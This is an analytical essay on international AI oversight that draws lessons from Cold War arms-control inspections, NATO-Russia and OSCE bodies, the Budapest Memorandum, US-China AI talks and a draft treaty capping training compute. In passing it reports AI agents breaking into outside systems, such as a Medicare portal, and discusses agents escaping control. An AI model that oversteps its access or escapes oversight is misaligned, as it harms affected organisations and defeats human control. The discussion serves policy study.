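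The CFE treaty's limits were a more serious problem. They did not cover drones or long-range precision missiles, which Graef thinks any future treaty would have to include. Richter found in 2021 that they had no stabilising effect around the Baltic and Black Seas, where the danger was greatest. But the members had negotiated better limits twice, in 1996 and 1999. The Florence agreement covers the same five kinds of weapon, yet its parties were still inspecting one another 25 years later.

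Open Skies is the strongest evidence that politics mattered most. It had no weapon limits to go out of date and its aircraft worked, but it still failed. Disputes over the status of Georgia's breakaway regions damaged both treaties. Graef similarly concludes that the treaties lost their importance because the two sides never agreed on Russia's place in Europe.

Russia and European governments still disagree about where each side may station its forces. In November 2026 European officials said they were willing to discuss reviving some of the old agreements. UNN's *Europe is ready to discuss with Russia the revival of Cold War-era* (2026) gives Open Skies as an example, and Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) also mentions limits on missile deployments. At talks in Abu Dhabi that month, Russia asked for NATO's troops and bases to return to their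 1997 positions, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO within its 1997 borders*. Poland and Estonia rejected any such deal. Negotiators could copy the old inspection rules quickly, but they would still have to settle where forces may be stationed.

### What could work for data centres

As with the Balkan cases, any comparison with AI here is an inference. The timetable is probably the easiest part to copy. A state could give 36 hours' notice of a visit and name the data centre only after its inspectors had landed. A company could not move tens of thousands of chips out of a building in nine hours, but its engineers could stop a training run or move it elsewhere in minutes. A surprise visit would therefore be a good way to check how many chips were there, but inspectors would also need records that the company could not change to check how the chips had been used the week before.

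A state that had agreed to remove or destroy some chips could also let inspectors record the chips' serial numbers before and after, as the CFE members did with tanks. Inspectors could not confirm the deletion of a model in the same way, because a company can erase one copy of the weights in front of them and keep another.

The two-metre door rule shows most clearly how much the CFE treaty depended on the size of weapons. Escorts could keep inspectors out of rooms with doors no wider than two metres, even if that closed off half a base, without weakening the count, because a tank could not fit through them. Chips fit through any door, but a big cluster needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so aircraft or satellites could help to find large undeclared data centres. They would be much less help with small ones, and they would not show whether a large one was training a dangerous model or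 serving video.

Shielding secret equipment from inspectors would also be harder in a data centre. A tank's armour may be secret, but an inspector can count the tank without learning how it works. In a data centre, the code that an inspector needs to understand may be what the company wants to protect.

States should not copy the quota rule without changes. If the number of inspections depends on how many sites a state declares, the state can avoid inspections by declaring fewer sites, as the Soviet figures showed. The largest AI data centres are few enough that inspectors could visit every one each year, or stay permanently, instead of taking a 15% sample. A right to refuse inspections of undeclared sites would be more dangerous for AI than it was for tanks, because satellites could often detect what a host was hiding from inspectors in 1992 but could not detect what was happening inside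 a server.

NATO's grid would suit an agreement in which several American allies help to inspect China. Beijing might object that it had no allies to share its own inspections with. The CFE quotas partly address this objection, since they fixed how many visits a state had to accept regardless of how many countries were on the other side. Under similar quotas, China would have more work than any single American ally, but it would not have to accept more inspections as more allies took part.

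The sharing of images under Open Skies could be most useful to states without large data centres. Portugal had to accept only two flights a year, but it could buy the images from other members' flights. An AI agreement could similarly give countries like Australia copies of inspection reports, even if they had no data centres worth inspecting. Companies would probably resist, because the CFE rules let the inspecting state decide whether to publish its team's findings, and a company with trade secrets in the building would want to make that decision itself.

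## Joint councils and security assurances between Russia and the West

Inspectors can count a country's tanks, but other countries have to decide how to respond. For that, Russia and Western governments set up joint councils, agreed on rules for making decisions together, and made promises about their own conduct. Depending on the arrangement, a state got a voice in decisions, a veto over them, or an assurance about how others would act.

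A state with a voice takes part in the discussion, but the other states can then act as they like. Russia got a voice at NATO in 1997. A state with a veto can block a decision, as every member of the OSCE can. An assurance is a promise by other states about how they will behave, and the state that receives it may have no seat on any council. Ukraine received assurances in 1994 when it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons.

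### A voice at NATO

NATO's *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (1997) created the Permanent Joint Council shortly before the alliance invited its first former Warsaw Pact members. Russia opposed the enlargement, and NATO hoped that a council would make it easier for Russia to accept. Ambassadors were to meet every month, and foreign and defence ministers twice a year. NATO's secretary general chaired the meetings jointly with a Russian representative and a representative of one NATO country in rotation. The two sides promised to consult promptly if any member of the council saw a threat to its security. But the Act expressly denied each side a veto over the other's actions.

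NATO's members usually settled their position before meeting Russia in the council, a format that NATO (2024) calls "NATO+1". When NATO started bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in March 1999, despite Russia's objections, Russia walked out of the council. It returned in July, at first only to discuss Kosovo, where Russian and NATO troops were by then serving together, and resumed normal meetings in 2000. Russia could fairly complain that its objections had changed nothing, though it had accepted in writing in 1997 that NATO could go ahead without it.

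The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave both sides a reason to try again. In Rome in May 2002 they replaced the old council with the NATO-Russia Council, in which Russia sat as one of 20 equal members. The secretary general now chaired alone, and any member could call an extraordinary meeting. The council decided by consensus, so Russia could block any of its decisions, but it still could not block what NATO did outside the council.

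The new council planned a joint assessment of the terrorist threat to peacekeepers in the Balkans, work on rescuing submarine crews, and joint exercises in theatre missile defence. Until 2014 the two sides cooperated against terrorism, drug trafficking and piracy, according to *NATO destroys all relations with Russia* in The Independent (Uganda). They also trained anti-drug officers from Afghanistan and Central Asia, and helped the Afghan air force maintain its Russian-built helicopters. In all these projects the two sides faced a common outside danger, and neither had to restrain the other.

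It is hard to say how much the new seating contributed to the better results. The 2002 council took its list of subjects from the 1997 Act, so the shared fear of terrorism may explain the improvement more than the seating does.

Giving its members equal seats did not keep the council meeting during crises either. NATO suspended formal meetings after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 and resumed them in 2009, according to Beyond the Horizon's *The Rise and Fall of the NATO-Russia Council*. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO ended all practical cooperation but said that ambassadors could still meet. They met in June 2014 and then not again until April 2016. MEMRI quotes NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, as saying after that meeting that the two sides had "profound and persistent disagreements".

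NATO lists 11 meetings from 2016 to January 2022, with Ukraine first on the agenda. Vladislav Maslennikov, a Russian foreign ministry official, complained that NATO had reduced every subject to Ukraine, in remarks Lenta.ru reported in January 2026. The complaint is weak, since Russia's conduct in Ukraine was the main reason the two sides had stopped cooperating.

The NATO-Russia Council last met on 12 January 2022, while Russian troops were gathering around Ukraine, and Russia invaded six weeks later. On 3 December 2025 Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, announced that NATO's secretary general had told ministers that the council no longer existed. TASS's *NATO has decided to disband NATO-Russia Council, says Sikorski* quotes him as adding that the Founding Act was no longer in effect. However, the historian Ignaz Lozo (2026) writes in *Russia’s history myths unmasked* that the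 Act might officially still be in force.

The governments had intended the first council to be their main forum for consultation in a crisis. But Russia stopped attending in 1999, and NATO suspended the meetings in 2008 and cut them back in 2014. Each time, one side refused to talk in order to punish the other, so the councils met least often during crises.

### A veto at the OSCE

The OSCE has 57 members and decides by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no government formally objects. An objection from San Marino has the same effect as one from the United States. The rule dates from the 1970s, when neither the Soviet Union nor the West would have joined a body in which the other side's friends could outvote it.

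One government can therefore obstruct almost any part of the organisation's work:

- **Budgets.** Members could not agree on a regular budget in 2024, according to Friesendorf and Kartsonaki (2025), in *OSCE Insights*. The last one they had agreed on was for 2021.
- **Missions.** A mission's mandate runs for a limited time, so a government can close the mission by refusing to renew it. Russia did this to the mission in Georgia after the 2008 war and to the monitoring mission in Ukraine in March 2022. Azerbaijan did it to the office in Armenia in 2017.
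- **Appointments.** The OSCE's four most senior posts all fell vacant in July 2020. Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey had objected to two of the people holding them, and the agreement on all four collapsed. Russia later kept Estonia from chairing the organisation in 2024, and Malta took its place.

The Ukraine mission shows the strength and the weakness of the rule. Russia consented to the mission in March 2014, within days of annexing Crimea, and unarmed monitors worked in Ukraine for eight years. Tanner (2025), in *European Security in Flux*, credits them with pioneering the use of drones to monitor a ceasefire. A body without Russia could hardly have sent monitors into areas that Russian-backed forces held. But the monitors could only report violations, and Tanner blames the failure of the ceasefire agreements partly on the lack of any way to enforce them. Russia ended the mission when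 it no longer wanted monitors there.

OSCE members have found some ways around a veto. Ukraine's supporters fund a separate OSCE programme in Ukraine through voluntary contributions. The Moscow Mechanism allows ten members together to send experts to investigate serious human rights abuses in another member state without its consent. Governments have used it several times against Russia, and some of the experts' reports document abuses in Ukraine. The experts can publish their findings but can't impose penalties.

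In 1992 the members went further and agreed that, in cases of gross violations, they could act against a state without its consent. They used this rule, known as "consensus minus one", to suspend Yugoslavia that July. Every other member must still agree, so a single ally can protect an accused state. The rule has been no use against Russia because Belarus would not agree.

Despite the veto, members agreed in December 2024 to appoint a new secretary general and three heads of institutions, and to extend the remaining field missions. A year later, ministers were still cooperating on issues such as human trafficking and media freedom. Modern Diplomacy's *OSCE Ministerial Aftermath* observes that this work is now largely separate from the central military security questions, where a veto does the most damage.

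### The Minsk Group

The OSCE also gave three major powers, France, Russia and the United States, the joint task of seeking a settlement over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenians and Azerbaijanis fought over this region of Azerbaijan, which had an Armenian majority, as the Soviet Union collapsed. The OSCE's predecessor created the Minsk Group in 1992 to find a settlement, and the three powers chaired it together from 1997.

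Russia, the United States and France, the co-chairs of the Minsk Group, agreed more over Nagorno-Karabakh than the Contact Group had over Bosnia. Their 2007 proposal would have returned the surrounding districts to Azerbaijan and given the region a temporary status, with a later vote on its future. They continued to issue joint statements after Russia annexed Crimea. But a settlement needed the consent of both Armenia and Azerbaijan, and none of the co-chairs was willing to force them. Both countries had reasons to wait, because Armenian forces already held the land and Azerbaijan was using its oil money to build a stronger army.

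Azerbaijan took back much of the territory in a six-week war in 2020. Russia negotiated the ceasefire without the other two co-chairs and sent almost 2,000 peacekeepers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the three co-chairs stopped working together. In September 2023 Azerbaijan seized the rest of the region in about a day, with the Russian peacekeepers still there, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Armenia and Azerbaijan then asked the OSCE to close the Minsk Group, and all 57 members agreed on 1 September 2025. Tanner treats the OSCE's role in the conflict as ending in 2020, which is more realistic.

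The effort failed because the two governments whose consent mattered most had never accepted a plan, and the co-chairs' agreement could not make up for that. The quarrel among the major powers did not cause the failure, although it removed whatever chance was left after 2022.

### The Budapest Memorandum

According to Belenkina and Zsámboki's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up, behind the United States and Russia. It included about 1,900 strategic warheads, the kind that long-range missiles and bombers carry. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have fired the weapons.

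On 5 December 1994 Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest. Ukraine was joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a state without nuclear arms and had committed itself to removing every nuclear weapon from its territory. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996. In return, the three powers made six promises, which stand in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994):

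1. To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. Not to threaten or use force against its territory or independence, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows.
3. Not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over it.
4. To seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
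5. Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joins a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies.
6. To consult, together with Ukraine, if a situation raises a question about these commitments.

In the first five points, the three powers "reaffirm" commitments, many of which they had already made to all states. Each power makes promises only about its own conduct, so if Russia broke point 1, Britain and the United States would owe Ukraine only a consultation.

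Point 4 is the only promise of help, and it appears to apply only to nuclear aggression. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's summary in *Budapest Memorandum* omits this condition, which makes the promise sound much stronger than it is. Any help would also have to come from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Point 6 sets no deadline for consultations and no consequence for a signatory that stays away.

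Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that the memorandum did not contain the security guarantees Ukraine had demanded. The English title uses the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. But the six points are the same in each language, so the stronger word in the title did not add a duty to defend anyone.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the memorandum is a treaty. The legal scholar Thomas Grant uses it to examine how to tell a legal instrument from a political one. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, seven months after the annexation of Crimea. Its legal status affects whether Russia broke an additional legal obligation, but makes little difference to what Britain and the United States owed Ukraine, because a binding promise to consult would still require only consultation.

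Ukraine invoked that promise when Russian forces took over Crimea. On 5 March 2014 its foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, who was also in the city, did not join them. President Vladimir Putin had suggested the day before that Ukraine's revolution might have produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. If that argument were accepted, security assurances would not survive a change of power in the country that received them. On 15 March Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea.

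On 19 February 2022 President Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum, without success, and was asking for a fourth time. Russia invaded five days later. NATO's *Relations with Russia* (2024) lists the memorandum among the commitments that Russia broke. The United States and Britain chose to send Ukraine large quantities of weapons. This went far beyond the memorandum's terms, and Ukraine could not have demanded it under them.

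Ukraine may still have been right to give up the warheads. Ash Carter, a former American defence secretary, called it "the right choice" at a conference at Harvard's Belfer Center on the memorandum's 25th anniversary. Keeping the weapons would have been expensive for a new and poor country, and would have set both Russia and the West against it. But they might have deterred Russia in 2014 if Ukraine had gained control of them by then. The assurances were probably the best Ukraine could get, but they were a poor substitute for a defence.

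### Acting against a leading member

Two writers on the OSCE connect it with AI. In the volume that Friesendorf and Kartsonaki edited, Nicolò Miotto proposes that states use the Vienna Document, under which they notify each other of military exercises, as a model for transparency about military AI. Russia's war has made an update to the document unlikely, but he thinks states could do this without one. Tanner wants the OSCE to address AI and drones, perhaps starting with a voluntary exchange of information about drones. Neither discusses the companies that develop frontier models, so what follows is an inference.

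A body that oversees frontier AI would eventually have to act against the United States or China. Removing the accused government's vote would help, but if all the other members still had to agree, one ally could block action, as Belarus can for Russia. The members would need to be able to act by majority vote, which the two leading states are the least likely to accept.

States might accept a rule under which a set number of members could start an investigation, as in the Moscow Mechanism, but could not order a penalty. Access would be a harder problem than in human rights investigations, because investigators kept out of a data centre would have few outside witnesses to interview, whereas experts kept out of Russia could still interview refugees. Members would therefore have to grant access when they joined, before anyone accused them.

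An AI body could also change what happens when members disagree. The Ukraine mission ended because its renewal needed every member's consent and Russia objected. If ending the mission had required consensus instead, Russia could not have closed it alone. An AI body could give its inspectors permanent mandates and carry over the previous year's budget automatically. A member could still refuse to admit inspectors or leave the body, but it would have to do so openly rather than through a procedural vote.

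If a state accepts assurances in return for giving up something valuable, such as the right to train its own powerful models, the other states should specify what they will do, and by when, if one of them breaks its word. A promise to consult is a weak assurance because a state that breaks it loses very little.

Defenders of the old forums reply, with some evidence, that even a blocked forum keeps people talking. At a meeting of the NATO-Russia Council in May 2018, four years after cooperation had ended, NATO and Russia briefed each other on their coming exercises. Such a briefing can keep a commander from mistaking an exercise for an attack, but it can do little to stop a government that is planning to attack, as the meeting of January 2022 showed.

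Some contacts have also outlasted the council. In October 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko said that Russia had an emergency channel to NATO and used it when necessary, according to Kommersant. Gândul's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui război accidental cu NATO* reports that a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters told Politico that its channels with Russia were open. He would not say whether the two top commanders had spoken.

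This is a stronger argument for keeping a channel than for keeping a blocked council. A direct line could be more useful when an AI agent escapes than it was over Ukraine, because both sides might want to stop the agent. But if the line belongs to the same body that judges its members, an angry government may cut it off along with all other contact. A separate line staffed by technical officials would be more likely to last through the dispute.

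## Agreements centred on the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and open a channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither accepted a limit on its own developers. Ten months earlier, researchers at an American institute had drafted a far stricter agreement, under which the two governments would lead a worldwide ban on large training runs and govern a joint body to oversee it. The draft could work only if both governments wanted to restrain themselves, and so far there is little sign that they do.

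### How the talks began

Officials from the two countries first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* rates this above any agreement the two governments had reached on other shared problems in fifteen years, but this overlooks their 2014 joint announcement on climate change. The Lima statement was short and non-binding. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) points out that the two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years after the Geneva meeting.

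Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Their trade negotiators took on most of the coordination because they already met often. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that this would steer the talks towards export controls.

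In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) instead propose keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Experts would exchange technical practices for dealing with cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. Citing the stalled Geneva meeting, they also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. Their agenda would be easier to agree on, but Beijing may see little point in talks that leave out chips.

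### Two versions of the September agreement

US and Chinese trade teams discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Each government published a list of results after the visit. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports the Chinese one.

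| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

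Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general, but it could cause trouble in a binding agreement. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government could claim that the agreement did not cover a break-in by an ordinary hacking agent.

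Xi told Trump during the visit that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Neither list of results includes that principle.

More importantly, neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side will be able to warn the other promptly about "serious incidents", but he did not explain what makes an incident serious.

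If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers during a test, nothing in the published texts would require the US government to report the break-in or set a deadline for doing so, and nothing would entitle the Chinese company to the agent's records. The US government also might not know about the break-in. A government can pass on only what its companies have told it, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal.

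*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives one possible definition of a critical incident. Its list includes the theft of model weights, harmful cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, failures of biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. The article suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours.

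That list was meant mainly for companies reporting to regulators, and two rival states would have trouble adopting all of it. If someone stole an American model's weights, the US government would probably suspect China and would not want to reveal what it knew. An escaped AI agent suits the channel better, because the government that reports it may need the other's help to stop it.

No published commitment requires either government to disclose a danger, so the United States and China have not yet divided any oversight between them.

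### Shenzhen

The next occasion for talks was the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Before he left for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. Trump told NBC that they had agreed guardrails were good. But at the APEC summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that people had to watch. Trump's statements are consistent with guardrails that each country sets for itself, but not with a joint overseer.

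The leaders may also have gone beyond the Lima statement. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent says they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement includes this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for humans. An officer who approves a machine's target in two seconds would still count as involved, so the promise means little until the two governments put in writing what it covers.

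It is unclear whether the formal round of talks due in November took place. Global Times and VOA report what the leaders said about AI, but neither mentions a session of the dialogue, a definition of an incident or a working channel. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the next exchange. If so, it lacked the technical experts whom MacCarthy and Schonander consider essential.

Trump and Xi also held a summit with President Vladimir Putin of Russia that day. The resulting short "Declaration toward Peace" appears to omit AI. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists its four subjects as nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel production and the immunity of state officials. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* mentions AI only when discussing Trump's separate meeting with Xi.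 Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. The meeting somewhat resembled a concert of great powers, and European leaders complained about their absence, but the three presidents did not use it to discuss overseeing AI together.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Neither government's September list includes AI talks at the summit.

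### Chips outside both countries

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Remote access weakens ordinary export controls because a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia, without importing them. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rules.

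The United States already allows some chip sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Under the new rules, it also claims a say in who may use chips in other countries' data centres. These rules are unilateral, like the earlier export controls.

A joint overseer would still need some of the same information, because it could not tell who was training a large model without knowing who was renting the chips. If Washington collects that information only to hold China back, Beijing has good reason to distrust a later request for the same records in the name of safety. The timing also suggests that the two governments will struggle to keep chips out of their AI talks, whatever the official agenda.

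### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The strictest proposal built around the two countries comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out treaty articles with comments on each. They define superintelligence as an AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on track to make such a system safe in time, and their agreement would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

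The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run takes:

- **Up to 10^22 operations:** anyone may train a model without approval.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24:** the developer must report the run beforehand, get approval, accept monitoring and use only training methods on an approved list.
- **Above 10^24:** no one may train the model.
- **Further training of a finished model:** the ban starts at 10^23.

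The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in both the FRONTIER Act and China's draft export controls. It would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations and is already far from the frontier. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors could not watch every computer, so the draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 989 trillion operations a second at full speed, or about 1.6 × 10^16 for all 16, so they would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. In practice chips run well below full speed, so a secret run would take longer.

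The cap on chips is less useful for enforcing the lower limit. The same 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so a developer could fairly easily carry out a reportable run without reporting it. That would matter most if the run tested a new training method.

The draft's most controversial rule bans some AI research, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a permitted run of 10^24 operations could do what takes 10^26 today. Unless the research stopped too, the members would have to keep lowering the limits until they applied to home computers. Research is much harder for inspectors to track than chips, so the draft relies on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the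 researchers, estimated in the draft to number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint a Director-General for four years. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate chip tracking, the monitoring of chip use and the research limits.

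| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Banning large training runs and restricted research | Each government, in its own jurisdiction |
| Finding existing chips | National police and intelligence agencies, working together |
| Monitoring chips and permitted training runs | The coalition, coordinated by the Technical Body |
| Updating definitions and approved training methods | The Technical Body, subject to a veto by any Council member |
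| Checking the other leading power | The United States and China separately, as well as through the coalition |
| Sanctions and other penalties | Member states |

The scheme therefore combines three forms of oversight. Each government would enforce the bans in its own territory, governments would pool much of the monitoring, and the United States and China would still check each other. Some work would be duplicated, but neither country would have to trust the joint body completely.

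The Council would decide by consensus, so each founder would have a veto, as every member of the OSCE has. A deadlock would do less damage than at the OSCE in one respect, because the training limits are in the agreement and would stay in force if the two governments could not agree to change them. In an emergency, the Director-General could also tighten the limits for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. But the Council adopts the budget, so either founder could still block the inspectors' funding.

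Inspections are a more serious problem. Article III requires consensus for every "proactive" decision and makes the Council responsible for approving challenge inspections. Read on its own, it would let China and the United States each block inspections of sites on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say that they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Under that rule, a council of two could stop an inspection only if both governments voted against it. A final text would have to make the chemical weapons rule explicit so that a government suspected of a violation could not block the inspection alone.

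The agreement would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a member state. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement used for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by the AI agreement and open its chip factories to inspection. This would resolve the question of status, but Taiwan would have no vote in the body inspecting its most valuable industry, and Beijing would have a veto over it.

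### Joining and staying out

The draft is meant to have worldwide membership because a ban in two countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would lose the right to own or run the chips that the agreement covers, and could face export controls and sanctions from members. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions to disrupt the project. The draft compares this with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

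Joining the agreement would not bring a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states, or those with particular leverage over AI, to negotiate for one. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could probably negotiate for a seat. Most countries would accept rules that the United States and China controlled, though the Council could invite some of them to its discussions. Every new Council member would get a veto, so the founders would have reason to admit very few.

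Threats that work on a small country would not work on either founder. If Beijing found that an American company was training a banned model with its government's approval, it could impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but it could not expect the Council to vote for penalties. The agreement would last only as long as both governments preferred it to a race.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would give up the American lead, would risk exposing secrets and could help authoritarian governments. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, and the September dialogue is roughly that kind of step. But governments can hold such a dialogue for many other reasons, so it is weak evidence that they will go further.

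### Would they restrain themselves?

Optimists about an agreement start from fears that the two governments share. The GCSP article finds the same four dangers in policy documents from many countries: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. South Korean and Chinese documents and an American draft bill also put the most powerful models at about 10^26 training operations. Many of these governments want such models tested before release and serious incidents reported quickly.

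The article is right about the fears, but not all of them lead to self-restraint. If terrorists might use a model to design a virus, Washington and Beijing can both keep the model away from terrorists and still use it themselves. In May, Bessent promised a protocol for this purpose. Cyberattacks are harder to agree on, because each government fears the other's hackers at least as much as it fears criminals. Only the fear of losing control gives a government a reason to stop its own developers, and the article concedes that this is the most debated of the four fears.

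The political analyst Anton Leicht thinks the two governments' interests will not support a preventive agreement. His paper *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before this year's incidents, argues that the United States needs little from anyone else. Most frontier models are American, so Washington could deal with most of their dangers through its own laws. This argument was strong when Chinese models were further behind. It is weaker now that hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations abroad, because only Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing it.

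Leicht leaves China's internal incentives aside. Most of the leading developers are American, so China needs American restraint more than the United States needs Chinese restraint. Chinese leaders also speak often of human control. But China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can control frontier models, it may instead put good-enough AI into factories and military hardware and try to stop the United States from turning better models into real advantages. A Chinese government could therefore fear losing control and still refuse to join a ban.

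Each government also has to think that avoiding a disaster matters more than winning. Suppose that one values victory at 20 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. If racing adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 100, and mutual restraint is clearly better. If it adds only 1%, the expected loss is 10, and the government will prefer to race. As this invented example shows, people who want the same things can disagree completely about a treaty if they estimate the risk differently. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance of human extinction, while Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the danger, would presumably put it much lower.

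The American lead makes restraint even less attractive. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year" and was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington had wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If each side believes that the other wants a slowdown only because it is behind, even a sincere offer will seem like a trick.

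Leicht's other main objection is that inspection could expose strategic secrets. To check an agreement, outsiders might need access to model weights, training methods or at least how much compute a model took, and both governments increasingly treat this information as secret. He says engineers can make inspection technically possible without making it acceptable to suspicious governments. Trump's refusal to "open it up" supports this view. But the Soviet Union and NATO were also suspicious of each other, and they still found a way to count each other's tanks. The risk to each government depends partly on how much the inspectors have to see.

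Leicht also thinks that AI changes too fast for treaties. Governments that start negotiating about jobs may end up worrying about weapons, and then they will reopen everything. Scher and colleagues think the same speed is a reason for governments to act early, because chips will spread and training will need fewer of them. Both arguments count against a ten-year negotiation but leave room for small agreements that governments can reach in months and revise later.

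Leicht expects agreements of that kind, but only after something has gone wrong. His examples include the 1922 treaty limiting the great powers' navies, signed once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need to continue it. The September incident channel partly fits his forecast, since it was quick and narrow and followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, before the worst of those incidents, so fear of misuse was enough to start them.

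On present evidence, Leicht is right about restraint, and the more hopeful writers are right that the two governments can agree on warnings and perhaps on testing methods. A severe accident could quickly change the judgement about restraint, and Leicht advises having short, separable proposals ready in case that happens. For example, each government could agree to tell the other whenever a developer on its territory starts a training run above 10^26 operations, a figure that already appears in draft rules on both sides. Such a notice would reveal far less than an inspection, but Leicht warns that governments may want to keep even the size of a training run secret.

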